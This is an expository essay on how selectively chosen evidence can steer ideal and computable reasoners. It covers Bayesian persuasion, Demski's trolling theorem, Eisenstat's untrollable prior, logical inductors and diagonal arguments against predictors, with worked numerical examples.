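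Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule is the accusers in the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. They could foresee that they would become more confident whatever they found, so what they found can't have been evidence. The buyer who believes everything the clever arguer tells her is in the same position, because she can foresee that he will raise her hopes whether or not there is a diamond in the box.

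The rule is about averages, so a reasoner may still know which way its belief will probably move. Suppose it is 90% sure of a scientific law and is about to see a test that a true law would certainly pass and a false one would pass half the time. The law has a 95% chance of passing, which would raise the reasoner's confidence to about 94.7%, and a 5% chance of failing, which would reduce it to zero. The average confidence after the test is still 90%. A manipulator could arrange such tests and nearly always raise the reasoner's confidence, but only a little, and at the risk of reducing it to zero.

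This limits how often anyone can move a belief a long way. If a reasoner gives a claim probability p, then by its own estimate the chance that somebody raises this to c is at most p/c. A higher chance would bring its average later belief above p, even if the belief fell to zero after every failed attempt. For example, the chance of moving an ideal reasoner from 0.1% to 99.9% is at most about one in a thousand. The troll could do this to a computable Bayesian every time, in about twenty steps.

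*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers two people who start with different beliefs. Roughly, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to her own starting belief. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, a prosecutor thinks 0.9, and a forensic test gives the right answer 80% of the time. The judge expects her belief to average 0.3 after the test. The prosecutor expects the judge's belief to average about 0.49, because he thinks a positive result is much more likely than she does. If he knows more than she does, he may be right. So a better-informed speaker can move even an ideal reasoner's belief in a direction that only the speaker foresees. This hardly seems like manipulation if the belief moves towards the truth.

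### A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing

Someone may be able to change what a reasoner does even if nobody can shift its average belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both believe a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

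The prosecutor can do better by choosing whom to question and which tests to run. He can't lie or hide anything, since the law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation. He designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. Here are the results for 100 defendants.

| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
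|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 defendants in the "guilt" column, half are guilty. The judge is therefore indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and in the model, she convicts when indifferent. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the investigation point to guilt for slightly fewer innocent people, and she would then prefer to convict.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

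Her beliefs are accurate throughout. They go to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the 0.3 she started with. The conviction rate is also the highest possible, since the limit p/c is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The judge is no worse off than without the evidence. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70. A full investigation would have let her get all 100 right, so the prosecutor has kept the entire benefit of the evidence. Thirty innocent people also go to prison who would otherwise have gone free, and the judge has no loss in the model only because 30 guilty people go to prison too.

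*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* has a similar example, in which a policymaker wants a firm to invest more and can decide how a central bank reports on the economy. The report that serves her best is right three times in four. The firm does no better with this report than with none.

A rational decision-maker can't lose on average from evidence that she understands, since she could always ignore it. A group that votes doesn't have this protection. Suppose a mayor proposes a scheme that will cost one of three voters $3 and give each of the other two $1, and nobody knows who will pay. Each voter expects to lose 33 cents on average, so all three vote no. The mayor then commissions an accurate study that reveals who will pay. The two who will gain now vote yes, and the scheme passes. Commissioning the study therefore costs each voter 33 cents on average, even though all three vote sensibly.

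The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her probability of guilt reaches one half. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to that probability, he couldn't raise the average fine, because her average belief would stay at 0.3 whatever he did. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can produce any pattern of beliefs that averages to the starting belief. The persuader benefits whenever he has something he would want his target to know and a small change from her starting belief wouldn't change her decision. The second condition nearly always holds when she has only a few options.

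Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of real persuaders who commit in advance to report whatever they find, such as medical researchers who have to register a trial before enrolling patients. Others may not, but Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader without this commitment never gains more than one who has it. So in their setting, where both sides start with the same beliefs, 60% is the most any prosecutor could achieve by any form of communication.

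The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, while the judge does. A small error can make the persuasion fail. If the judge's starting probability of guilt were 0.25 rather than 0.3, the investigation described above would raise it only to about 0.44, and she would acquit everyone.

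Control over evidence can sometimes benefit the people who receive it. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) mentions that Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy traffic information, and that a planner might make everyone better off by revealing only part of what it knows about banks' solvency. As with the judge, this can happen when everyone is fully rational and knows how the information came about.

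### A troll that the reasoner can predict

An ideal reasoner's protection depends on a correct model of the speaker, and a real reasoner may not have enough computing power to work out what that model implies. The patient troll looks like an easy case because his whole strategy might fit into a short program. He goes through the theorems of PA in a fixed order and proves "if x then t" for each one. A target with a million times his computing power could work out each of his statements long before he made it.

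This might protect the target, because evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it is surprising. If, given x and everything it has heard so far, the target was already 99.9% sure of t, hearing t lowers the odds of x by only a thousandth. If its remaining doubts shrank fast enough from one statement to the next, the troll could do only limited damage.

But when the troll goes through every theorem, the doubts of the computable reasoners Demski studied never shrink that fast. His argument applies however much computing power the target has and however simple the troll is. It is also stronger in one respect than the original trolling theorem, which provides a troll for each reasoner, because here a single troll defeats all of them.

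Strangely, the target can't just notice the pattern. Demski imagines a reasoner with a powerful method for predicting sequences built in, such as a limited version of Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and favours the short ones. Even this reasoner can't become nearly certain that the troll will stick to his program, although we would expect it to identify the program quickly. In this set-up, expecting the troll to prove t means believing that t is provable. If the reasoner gave any positive probability to the troll's going through his list forever, it would have to give at least that probability to all the theorems being true together, and a computable reasoner of this type must give that probability zero.

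The designer therefore has to drop at least one requirement. She could make the reasoner's probabilities uncomputable, but then nobody could run it. She could let the probabilities be incoherent. Or she could weaken the predictor so much that it never becomes certain of a pattern, however long the pattern continues.

More computing power may still delay the manipulation, because the proof covers only what happens in the limit and gives no rate. Suppose the target's doubt about the nth statement were one part in 1,000n. These doubts add up to an infinite total, so the odds of x would eventually go to zero, but halving them would take more than 10^300 statements, far more than any troll could present. Demski's argument doesn't rule out a reasoner that resists one particular list this well. A troll who searches for theorems that surprise his target would do better, but a stronger target presumably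 makes the search longer, though these results don't show by how much.

Demski also points out that a reasoner has nothing to update on if it has already proved a theorem by the time the troll presents it, so a reasoner that proves every theorem first is safe from him. However, it must do this without changing the order in which it looks for proofs. If it stays ahead by guessing what the troll will prove next and proving that, the troll is still choosing what it learns. It will prove "if x then t" for one theorem after another and lose confidence in x, just as if it had waited for him.

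This exception gave Demski little comfort, because a reasoner that sticks to its own order can still mislead itself.

### Believing a speaker and predicting him

The reasoners in that argument update on theorems, or on the fact that PA proves them. They don't update on a speaker's having stated them, as the standard reply recommends. Perhaps a listener who kept "X" separate from "the speaker says X" could predict the troll without getting into trouble. Demski later argued that she couldn't, provided she trusts him. A Bayesian listener who hears a series of remarks can't have all four of these properties:

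- She has a rich hypothesis space. If a program could list some set of statements, she gives at least a little probability to the speaker's listing exactly that set.
- She trusts the speaker, so that if he says X, she gives X probability 1. He may choose what to say, but she is sure he doesn't lie.
- She is minimally consistent, so that her probabilities for a sentence and its negation never sum to more than 1.
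- Her beliefs are computable.

To see why, suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of PA, slowly enough for her to keep up. Her hypothesis space is rich, so she already gave this some probability, say one in a million. Suppose also that each remark is twice as likely if he is working through this list as it is if he is doing anything else. Each remark then doubles the odds that he is, and after 21 she is about 68% sure.

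If he is, he will eventually state every theorem of PA. Since she believes whatever he says, she must now give every theorem a probability of at least 68%, including those nobody has proved. By minimal consistency, she gives every anti-theorem at most 32%. If her beliefs were computable, a program could use them to separate the theorems from the anti-theorems, which is impossible.

Demski labels this result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof, so it is less well established than the trolling theorem. The steps in the sketch seem sound. The conclusion also holds up fairly well if the listener distrusts the speaker a little. If the listener is 90% sure of whatever the speaker says, and 90% sure that the speaker is listing the theorems, the listener still gives each theorem a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

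One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be fairly sure that she was hearing the theorems of PA and still be mistaken about which sentences those are. For some theorem T that she doesn't recognise, she might think there was a 1% chance that the speaker would say T and a 99% chance that he would say "not T". Demski replied that the Bayesian notion of belief rules this out. Her hypothesis is that the speaker is running a particular program, which prints T at some definite point, perhaps as the ten-billionth remark. Given that hypothesis, the probability that he says T at that point is 1, whether or not she has worked this out.

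The listener can calculate how likely the speaker is to say T as his thousandth remark, or as any other, by running the program that far. But because she trusts him, her probability for T depends on whether he will ever say it. However long she runs the program without T appearing, she won't know whether it will appear later.

The commenter then objected that the problem comes from expecting a listener to reason now about everything an endless process will ever produce, and has little to do with honesty or filtering. Demski mostly accepted this. He said he had arrived at the argument while confused about filtered evidence, and that it was more a way to bother an orthodox Bayesian than news for people who already worked on logical uncertainty. He thought that, as research, it would be better framed as a negative result about whether one could modify Eisenstat's untrollable prior to learn more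 richly.

The commenter seems right that the speaker in the proof filters nothing that matters, since he eventually gets to every theorem. But the standard reply to filtered evidence requires the listener to model the speaker, and the argument shows that she can't always both model him well and trust him. Another commenter treated believing something as acting as well as possible given that it is true. In that sense, the listener can believe either that the speaker is honest or that he is running a certain program, but not both.

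An orthodox Bayesian might accept all this and give up computability. She could say that Bayes' theorem describes perfect reasoning, and that we already knew a physical computer can only approximate it. This position is consistent, but it leaves open how a real reasoner should treat a speaker who selects what to say. The patient troll's targets also show that a computable reasoner can follow Bayes' theorem exactly and still end up at any probability. Giving up one of the other properties has drawbacks too. A listener with a poorer hypothesis space could hear the theorems of PA for years without ever suspecting that PA was their source. A listener who wasn't minimally consistent would sometimes give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as logical inductors may do for a while, and a bookmaker could profit from that.

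### Partisan news

Demski's argument lacked a practical example of Bayesian updating going wrong, so a reader offered one. Two political camps each have many news sources and want to persuade us of their views. Some sources in each camp accurately report a selection of the facts, but we don't know which ones or how many. If we come to accept one camp's view, we will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. We use sources and their stories to judge each other, so there are two self-supporting sets of beliefs.

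The reader's argument rests on results about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximating the probabilities is also hard. Always answering "50%" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and no known fast method can guarantee a smaller error for every network. A single story might therefore be enough to move us from one camp's view to the other's, and we might be unable to work out which story should. The reader concluded that nobody can maintain rational opinions from partisan news.

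That conclusion goes too far. The hardness results are about the worst networks, and as one commenter pointed out, the reader didn't specify a network or prove that partisan news produces a bad one. Another said the conclusion isn't very interesting if it just follows from the difficulty of updating on anything at all. The reader answered that good approximations are fast when all the probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1, and that the trouble here comes from two belief systems that exclude each other. This is plausible, but without a worked-out network it is hard to tell how often a real newspaper reader would face the problem.

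One remedy is to listen to both sides. Yudkowsky describes this as the theory behind most courts, where either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence, so the court should see all of it. He thinks this works almost as well as one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, but less well for the many-sided questions that are common outside court. Kartik and colleagues found that adding speakers can leave the listener worse off when it costs something to disclose evidence that the listener can check, because each speaker may disclose less when others are disclosing too.

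A third commenter suggested siding with neither camp and reading the sources behind the stories, such as the text of a proposed law, a court's published ruling or a scientific paper. This would help for the same reason that reaching the theorems before the troll does helps a reasoner, and it has the same weakness. If a reader looks up only the laws and rulings in the headlines, the news still determines what she learns.

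## Can a reasoner be built that resists?

The trolling theorem applies to computable reasoners that respond to a proof of a sentence by discarding every case in which the sentence is false. Two designs escape it. Sam Eisenstat kept Bayes' theorem but changed what the reasoner updates on. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up strict Bayesian updating and built the logical inductor, a reasoner that works like a market. A troll can't swing either reasoner's belief between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, but he may be able to do it for a very long time.

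### A lottery of sentences

Eisenstat's prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, gives every sentence s a positive weight μ(s), with the weights summing to 1. It then draws sentences one at a time according to these weights, much as the prior for Demski's GLS-coherent reasoner did, but rejects a sentence only if truth tables can show that it contradicts those already accepted. A sentence's probability is again the chance that it is ever accepted.

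Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the draws as the statements revealed to the reasoner, in order. If the fifth thing the reasoner sees is a proof of s, it updates on "the fifth draw is s", which is more specific than "s is true".

A program can still calculate the probabilities, and the number of draws it has to consider is easy to work out. If x and "not x" each have a weight of 1%, every draw has at least a 2% chance of settling x, so the chance that x is still unsettled after 500 draws is less than one in 20,000.

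Now take any sentence φ that the announcements so far have neither established nor refuted. The next draw could be φ, with a probability of at least μ(φ), since throwing some sentences back only makes the others more likely. It could also be "not φ", written ¬φ, with a probability of at least μ(¬φ). So whatever the world has announced,

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ)

If φ and ¬φ each have a weight of 1%, no troll can push the reasoner's belief in φ below 1% or above 99% until someone settles φ.

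To compare this with the ordinary Bayesian, suppose there are fifty unrelated claims, x and t1 to t49. Each claim and each negation has a weight of 1%, and we ignore the tiny weights of all other sentences. Both reasoners start by giving every claim a probability of one half. The troll has proofs of t1 to t49 and announces "if x then t1", "if x then t2" and so on.

| Announcements so far | Ordinary Bayesian's belief in x | Eisenstat's reasoner's belief in x |
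|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 49 | about 2 in 10^15 | 2% |

Each announcement halves the Bayesian's odds for x. For Eisenstat's reasoner, "if x then t1" counts against x only because the lottery might draw "not t1" before it settles x, which would make x false. The lottery might instead draw x itself, or draw t1 first, in which case the implication no longer counts against x. After n announcements the probability of x is (1 − 1/2^(n+1))/(n + 1), which falls roughly as 1/n, and the next draw could still be x however many announcements the troll makes.

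### Why the order stops mattering

These limits alone would allow a belief to swing between 1% and 99% forever. Eisenstat's reasoner expects to learn eventually whether each sentence is true, and if it did, each belief would go to 0 or 1. But if it learns only theorems of PA, it never learns whether the undecidable sentences are true, so a separate proof is needed to show that its beliefs about them converge.

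Suppose φ weighs 1%. A finite set can contain φ, its negation and enough of the heaviest other sentences that everything outside the set weighs only 0.01% in total. Each draw is then a hundred times more likely to be φ than to be anything outside the set, so there is about a 99% chance that φ is drawn, and either accepted or rejected, before any outside sentence is drawn. The outside sentences therefore hardly affect whether φ is accepted.

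There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in the set true or false. The announcements can rule out each labeling only once, so after some day they rule out no more. From then on, all the announcements together can't move the probability of φ by more than about one percentage point. We can make this margin as small as we like by starting with a larger set.

The same argument shows that the final probabilities depend only on which sentences the world eventually announces, not on their order. If the world announces every theorem of PA, the reasoner's beliefs approach a fully coherent set of probabilities, although its beliefs on any one day are computable and so can't be fully coherent.

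The troll can still influence the result by leaving things out. In the example above, his 49 announcements reduce the probability of x to 2%. It stays there unless he or someone else later announces the statements t1 to t49 themselves, which removes every threat to x and returns its probability to 50%.

### Limits that are too weak, and patterns it can't learn

Because the weights sum to 1, at most a hundred sentences can weigh 1% or more, and at most a million can weigh a millionth or more. One reader of the result objected that the limits are therefore negligible for all but finitely many sentences. For example, if a sentence's weight is the chance of writing it by picking symbols at random from an alphabet of 16, a conjecture 100 symbols long weighs less than 10^-120. A guarantee that its probability can't fall below that weight rules out very little.

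A light sentence can also lose probability quickly. Suppose x is much lighter than ten unrelated theorems and their negations, each of which the reasoner gives an even chance. The troll announces that x implies each of the ten. The lottery will almost certainly settle all ten before it gets to x, and x can only survive if all ten come out true, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Even then x has only an even chance, so its probability falls from 1/2 to about 1/2,048. The ordinary Bayesian would have ended at 1/1,025, so Eisenstat's prior gives x no extra protection at this stage. (Its beliefs do still settle in the end, because only finitely many sentences are heavier than x.)

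We could give larger weights to the sentences we care about most, but the reader who raised the objection found this unnatural. Arithmetic has many infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, such as the separate cases of a proof by induction, and we would have to choose a few to protect.

The prior is also very bad at learning patterns. If a program has printed 0, 1 or 2 for each of its first thousand inputs, most of us would expect it to print one of those for the next input. But truth tables don't connect the claim about that input with the claims about earlier ones, so Eisenstat's reasoner hardly changes the probability it assigns to it.

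For the same reason, Eisenstat's reasoner never suspects a troll. After a million announcements of the form "if x then t", it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from the lottery. Demski's listener can't have all four properties at once, and Eisenstat's reasoner gives up the rich hypothesis space. It is protected against the troll partly because it doesn't model him.

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tried to add some learning to Eisenstat's lottery, which throws a sentence back only if it contradicts earlier ones. Appel's version keeps a pool of rules, each a fast program that accepts or rejects a list of sentences. New rules join at random if they accept everything announced so far. If some rules allow only the drawn sentence and others allow only its negation, one side is chosen at random with probability proportional to its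 total weight, and the losing rules leave the pool. A rule that the real announcements always obey is never removed because of them, so it gains influence over time.

One possible rule rejects any list that contains both "program M prints s" and "not s". A reasoner that learned this rule would trust each sentence M prints as it appears. It could do so even if it gave zero probability to all of M's infinite output being true. Appel thought this was nearly as useful as a rich hypothesis space.

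Appel called the argument for these properties handwaving and soon found a gap in it. Some rules would eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner then becomes nearly certain that such a rule will stop applying, even if the rule has held so far and always will. Eisenstat's lower limit doesn't carry over either, because when φ comes up, nearly all the weight may be on ¬φ. Resistance to trolls isn't among the properties that Appel expected the new prior to have.

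### Beliefs as prices

The logical inductor does learn patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues define it using a market in sentences, with four ingredients.

A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner's probabilities are prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true. On a day when the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.4, anyone can buy or sell these shares for 40 cents each.

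A *trader* is a strategy that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a program can work out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

*Exploitation* is harder to define because some shares never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a share in a sentence φ paid only when somebody proved φ, its price would just be the probability that φ is provable. Shares in an undecidable sentence and in its negation would both be worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "world", meaning every way of labelling all sentences true or false that is consistent with truth tables and the theorems published so far.

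Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. These trades cost a net $2.47. Until the deductive process publishes a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, the trader has lost $6.47 in a world where 1 + 1 = 2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. Once the proof is out, the trader is at least 53 cents ahead in every remaining world.

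A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its losses never exceed some fixed amount, on any day and in any world still possible on that day. A reasoner that no efficiently computable trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor for that deductive process.

Traders can gain even from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. When the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares become worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the trader could make this trade every day, it would exploit the reasoner.

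This also explains how an inductor learns patterns. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. If the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 were often priced well below $1 on day n, a trader could buy it, wait for the proof and repeat. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if the program takes vastly longer than n days to print its nth output. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the later digits of π, an inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

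### Setting prices that nobody can exploit

The case of one trader and one sentence shows why such prices exist. If the trader orders 10 × (0.6 − price) shares, it buys below 60 cents and sells above, so we can set the price at 60 cents, where it does nothing. If it buys at every price, we can set the price at $1, where a share can't gain in value. No price would work for a trader that bought one share at any price up to 60 cents and sold one at any higher price, because it would jump from buying to selling with no price at which it did nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, which also matters for sentences about the reasoner's own prices.

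A trader's orders usually depend on many prices at once. *Bounded oracle induction* notes that logical induction relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which ensures that suitable prices exist in this case. A program can search for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n.

There are infinitely many traders, but a program can list the efficient ones. The algorithm combines them into a "supertrader" that includes more of them each day. One trader's endless losses could cancel out another's endless gains, so the supertrader runs a separate copy of each trader for every possible loss limit and stops each copy at its limit. It also scales down their orders so that together they can lose at most a fixed sum, say $1. If any trader in the list could exploit the prices, the supertrader would make unlimited gains too, although much more slowly. But the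 algorithm sets each day's prices so that the supertrader gains almost nothing, which means none of the traders can exploit them.

### Buying low and selling high

An inductor's prices settle down because endless swings would let somebody make endless profits. Suppose the price of φ fell below 40 cents infinitely often and also rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 cents, hold it until the price was above 60 cents, sell it and start again. It would make at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40 cents. Such a trader would exploit the reasoner, so a logical inductor's prices can't behave like this. The same goes for any other pair of prices, so the price of every sentence converges. (The full proof has the trader build up and sell its holdings gradually, since orders must be continuous.)

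Now suppose the troll is the deductive process and publishes one theorem a day. He can look at the prices before choosing each theorem, because the algorithm uses only the theorems already published. If he is himself a program, his list of theorems is computable, which is all the definition requires. To carry out the trolling theorem's scheme, he would have to push some price below 1 cent and above 99 cents again and again, and the trader would make 98 cents each time. The algorithm doesn't let the trader profit without limit, so the troll has to stop eventually.

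More computing power wouldn't help the troll, because the trader that profits from the swings only compares today's price with two fixed numbers. It doesn't need information about why the price moved or what the troll is planning.

The troll also can't make the inductor end up certain of φ if the published theorems, taken together, neither prove nor refute it. In that case, φ's price settles strictly between $0 and $1. But he can still withhold theorems forever, and this may affect where the price settles. Eisenstat's prior guarantees that the same theorems lead to the same final price in any order, but the inductor's convergence doesn't.

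### Hearing X without knowing why

A Bayesian who hears a speaker say X is supposed to consider why the speaker chose to say it. A logical inductor can learn how much to trust such reports from what happened after earlier ones.

Suppose a newsletter reports a theorem each day that seems to support a new conjecture, and someone always settles that conjecture a month later. The editor prints only encouraging theorems, and 30% of the conjectures turn out to be true. If each report pushed the price of a share that pays $1 if the conjecture is true to 60 cents, a trader could sell one share a day and gain 30 cents a share on average. The trader could repeat this forever, keeping its bets small enough to survive a bad run, so the inductor's prices have to fall to about 30 cents. The inductor therefore learns to discount the editor's reports correctly without representing the editor or his motives.

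Something similar happens if a campaign is predictable. If an efficient program could predict that a troll would raise the price of each day's conjecture by 20 cents within a month, a trader would buy now and sell later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the price of each day's sentence comes close to the inductor's current expectation of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. This is a market version of the rule that an ideal reasoner's present belief equals its expected later belief.

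All this depends on having many similar cases and learning how they turned out. An inductor's beliefs about a sequence of claims are only guaranteed to be unbiased if it gets good feedback. The twin prime conjecture is a single, unsettled case, so an inductor that receives a selection of theorems about it would have to rely on whatever it had learned from other conjectures. If the newsletter's editor changed his policy, the prices might also be wrong until traders suited to the new policy had gained enough influence.

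The inductor lacks one of Demski's four properties, minimal consistency, though its prices for a sentence and its negation sum to $1 in the limit. Its prices also reflect the consequences of new information only gradually. If an inductor learns that two claims nearly always go together and then that one of them is true, it may take time to raise the price of the other.

### What the guarantee leaves out

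The criterion protects only against efficiently computable traders. A trader with enough computing power to calculate late digits of π could make money every day from an inductor's 10% prices. So more computing power can help a bookmaker win bets against an inductor, though it doesn't help a troll keep the inductor's prices swinging.

The choice of efficient traders is somewhat arbitrary. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers traders whose computing time can grow exponentially. It states a theorem that an ordinary inductor will also resist these traders if we use its prices from day 2^(2^n) as our prices for day n. Our first four days would use its prices from days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and our fifth would use its prices from about day 4.3 billion.

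A more serious limitation is that the criterion only concerns the long run. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense, since no trader could make unlimited gains from a billion days of finite errors. A troll might do whatever he liked during that time. Because a single loss doesn't count as exploitation under the criterion, he might also sell the reasoner one very bad bet, as in the earlier example where it lost $1,000.

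We can estimate roughly how many times the convergence argument allows the algorithm's prices to swing. Suppose the supertrader runs our buy-low, sell-high trader at a billionth of its full size. The supertrader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, and the other traders can lose at most $1 between them. So the reduced trader can gain at most $2, which is $2 billion at full size. At 20 cents a swing, the price could move between 40 and 60 cents up to ten billion times before this argument ruled out another swing. The real number may be far smaller, but the proof gives us no reason to expect this. Garrabrant and colleagues call the convergence bounds poor and the algorithm impractical.

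An inductor also doesn't fully learn general laws. It may come to expect a program to print 0, 1 or 2 on each new input, but never become certain that the program does so on every input. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can have beliefs that are coherent in the limit and also become certain of every universal claim as it sees all the instances. Giving up computability doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities of a reasoner that is certain of every arithmetical truth and whose belief in a universal claim is the limit of its beliefs about the first n cases.

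A later post, *variations of the garrabrant inductor*, suggests a change to the design for someone who only cares about one conjecture. The inductor would run its traders on that conjecture first, and then on other sentences in proportion to how much they affect the conjecture's price. According to the post, it would be hard to prove that this speeds things up, and it might not work in practice.

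*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies heuristic estimators, which estimate a quantity from the arguments they are given, whereas an inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. The paper builds on a proposal to presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument connects them. Someone who chose the arguments could presumably affect the estimate, so this approach wouldn't remove the problem of selection by itself.

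The inductor also has no method for choosing actions or deciding what to think about next. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory of agents that repeatedly face decisions without being able to calculate everything relevant to them, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still gives logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. The survey suggests that an agent could use logical induction to put a probability on a claim such as "my opponent will cooperate" while still looking for a proof.

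The table compares the two designs with the reasoner in the trolling theorem.

| | Trollable Bayesian | Eisenstat's prior | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a proof of s | Discards cases where s is false | Updates on s being the next draw | Resets prices so that traders can't exploit them |
| Can a troll swing its beliefs forever? | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on belief in an unsettled φ | None above 0 or below 1 | From μ(φ) to 1 − μ(¬φ) at all times | Strictly between 0 and 1, but only in the limit |
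| Same final belief for any order of proofs? | No, it may never settle | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Do φ and ¬φ sum to 1? | Always | Always | In the limit |
| Learns general patterns? | Depends on the prior | Hardly at all | Yes, if a program can generate the cases efficiently |

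## Can a reasoner be defeated by one that reasons at least as well?

An opponent who has a copy of a reasoner's program, and time to run it, can make every prediction it makes wrong. The opponent runs the copy, sees what the reasoner is about to predict, and does the opposite.

Suppose a program has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. It predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if the two are tied.

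| Round | Sequence so far | Prediction | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program gets all five wrong, although a child would have spotted the pattern. We could add a rule that detects alternation, but then the opponent would run the improved program and play against its predictions.

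Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The proof that no program can sort theorems from anti-theorems is another. Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn scientific inference into a formal system. In 1985, the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid applied the idea to probability forecasts.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and similarly for every other percentage. Suppose someone who can run the program she uses to make forecasts also controls the weather, and makes it rain exactly when her forecast is 50% or lower. Then it never rains on her 70% days and always rains on her 30% days. So every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences of outcomes, a result that *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) attributes to Dawid.

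### What the opponent needs

Legg showed that the defeating sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the opponent's program is the predictor's program plus a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction.

This limits what simple predictors can do. Suppose a predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, and the predictor is at least about as complex as that sequence, so it also has a complexity of roughly n or more. Legg shows that predictors not much more complex than this exist. (A simple predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a million random digits followed by endless 0s.)

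The opponent's sequence is computable, so a predictor that contains the opponent's program gets it right every time. But a second opponent can defeat that predictor. Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable sequence, and the argument doesn't apply to it only because it isn't computable, which means that neither the opponent nor the reasoner can run it.

The opponent must have the predictor's program and whatever data it takes as input, and he must finish running it before he has to move. If the predictor takes an hour over each prediction, he takes an hour plus the instant needed to flip the predicted bit. Legg points out that the results therefore also hold for measures of complexity that count computing time. If the opponent's computer were half as fast, he would still be calculating when his move was due. The patient troll, by contrast, could be far weaker than his target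 because he only had to list theorems.

### A coin the opponent can't see

A predictor can defend itself by tossing a fair coin to guess 0 or 1. If the opponent has to move before the coin lands, the predictor will be right half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

A predictor that randomises can't expect to do better against this opponent. Legg explains that the opponent can calculate how likely the predictor is to guess each symbol and then choose the less likely one, so the predictor's chance of being right is never much above one half.

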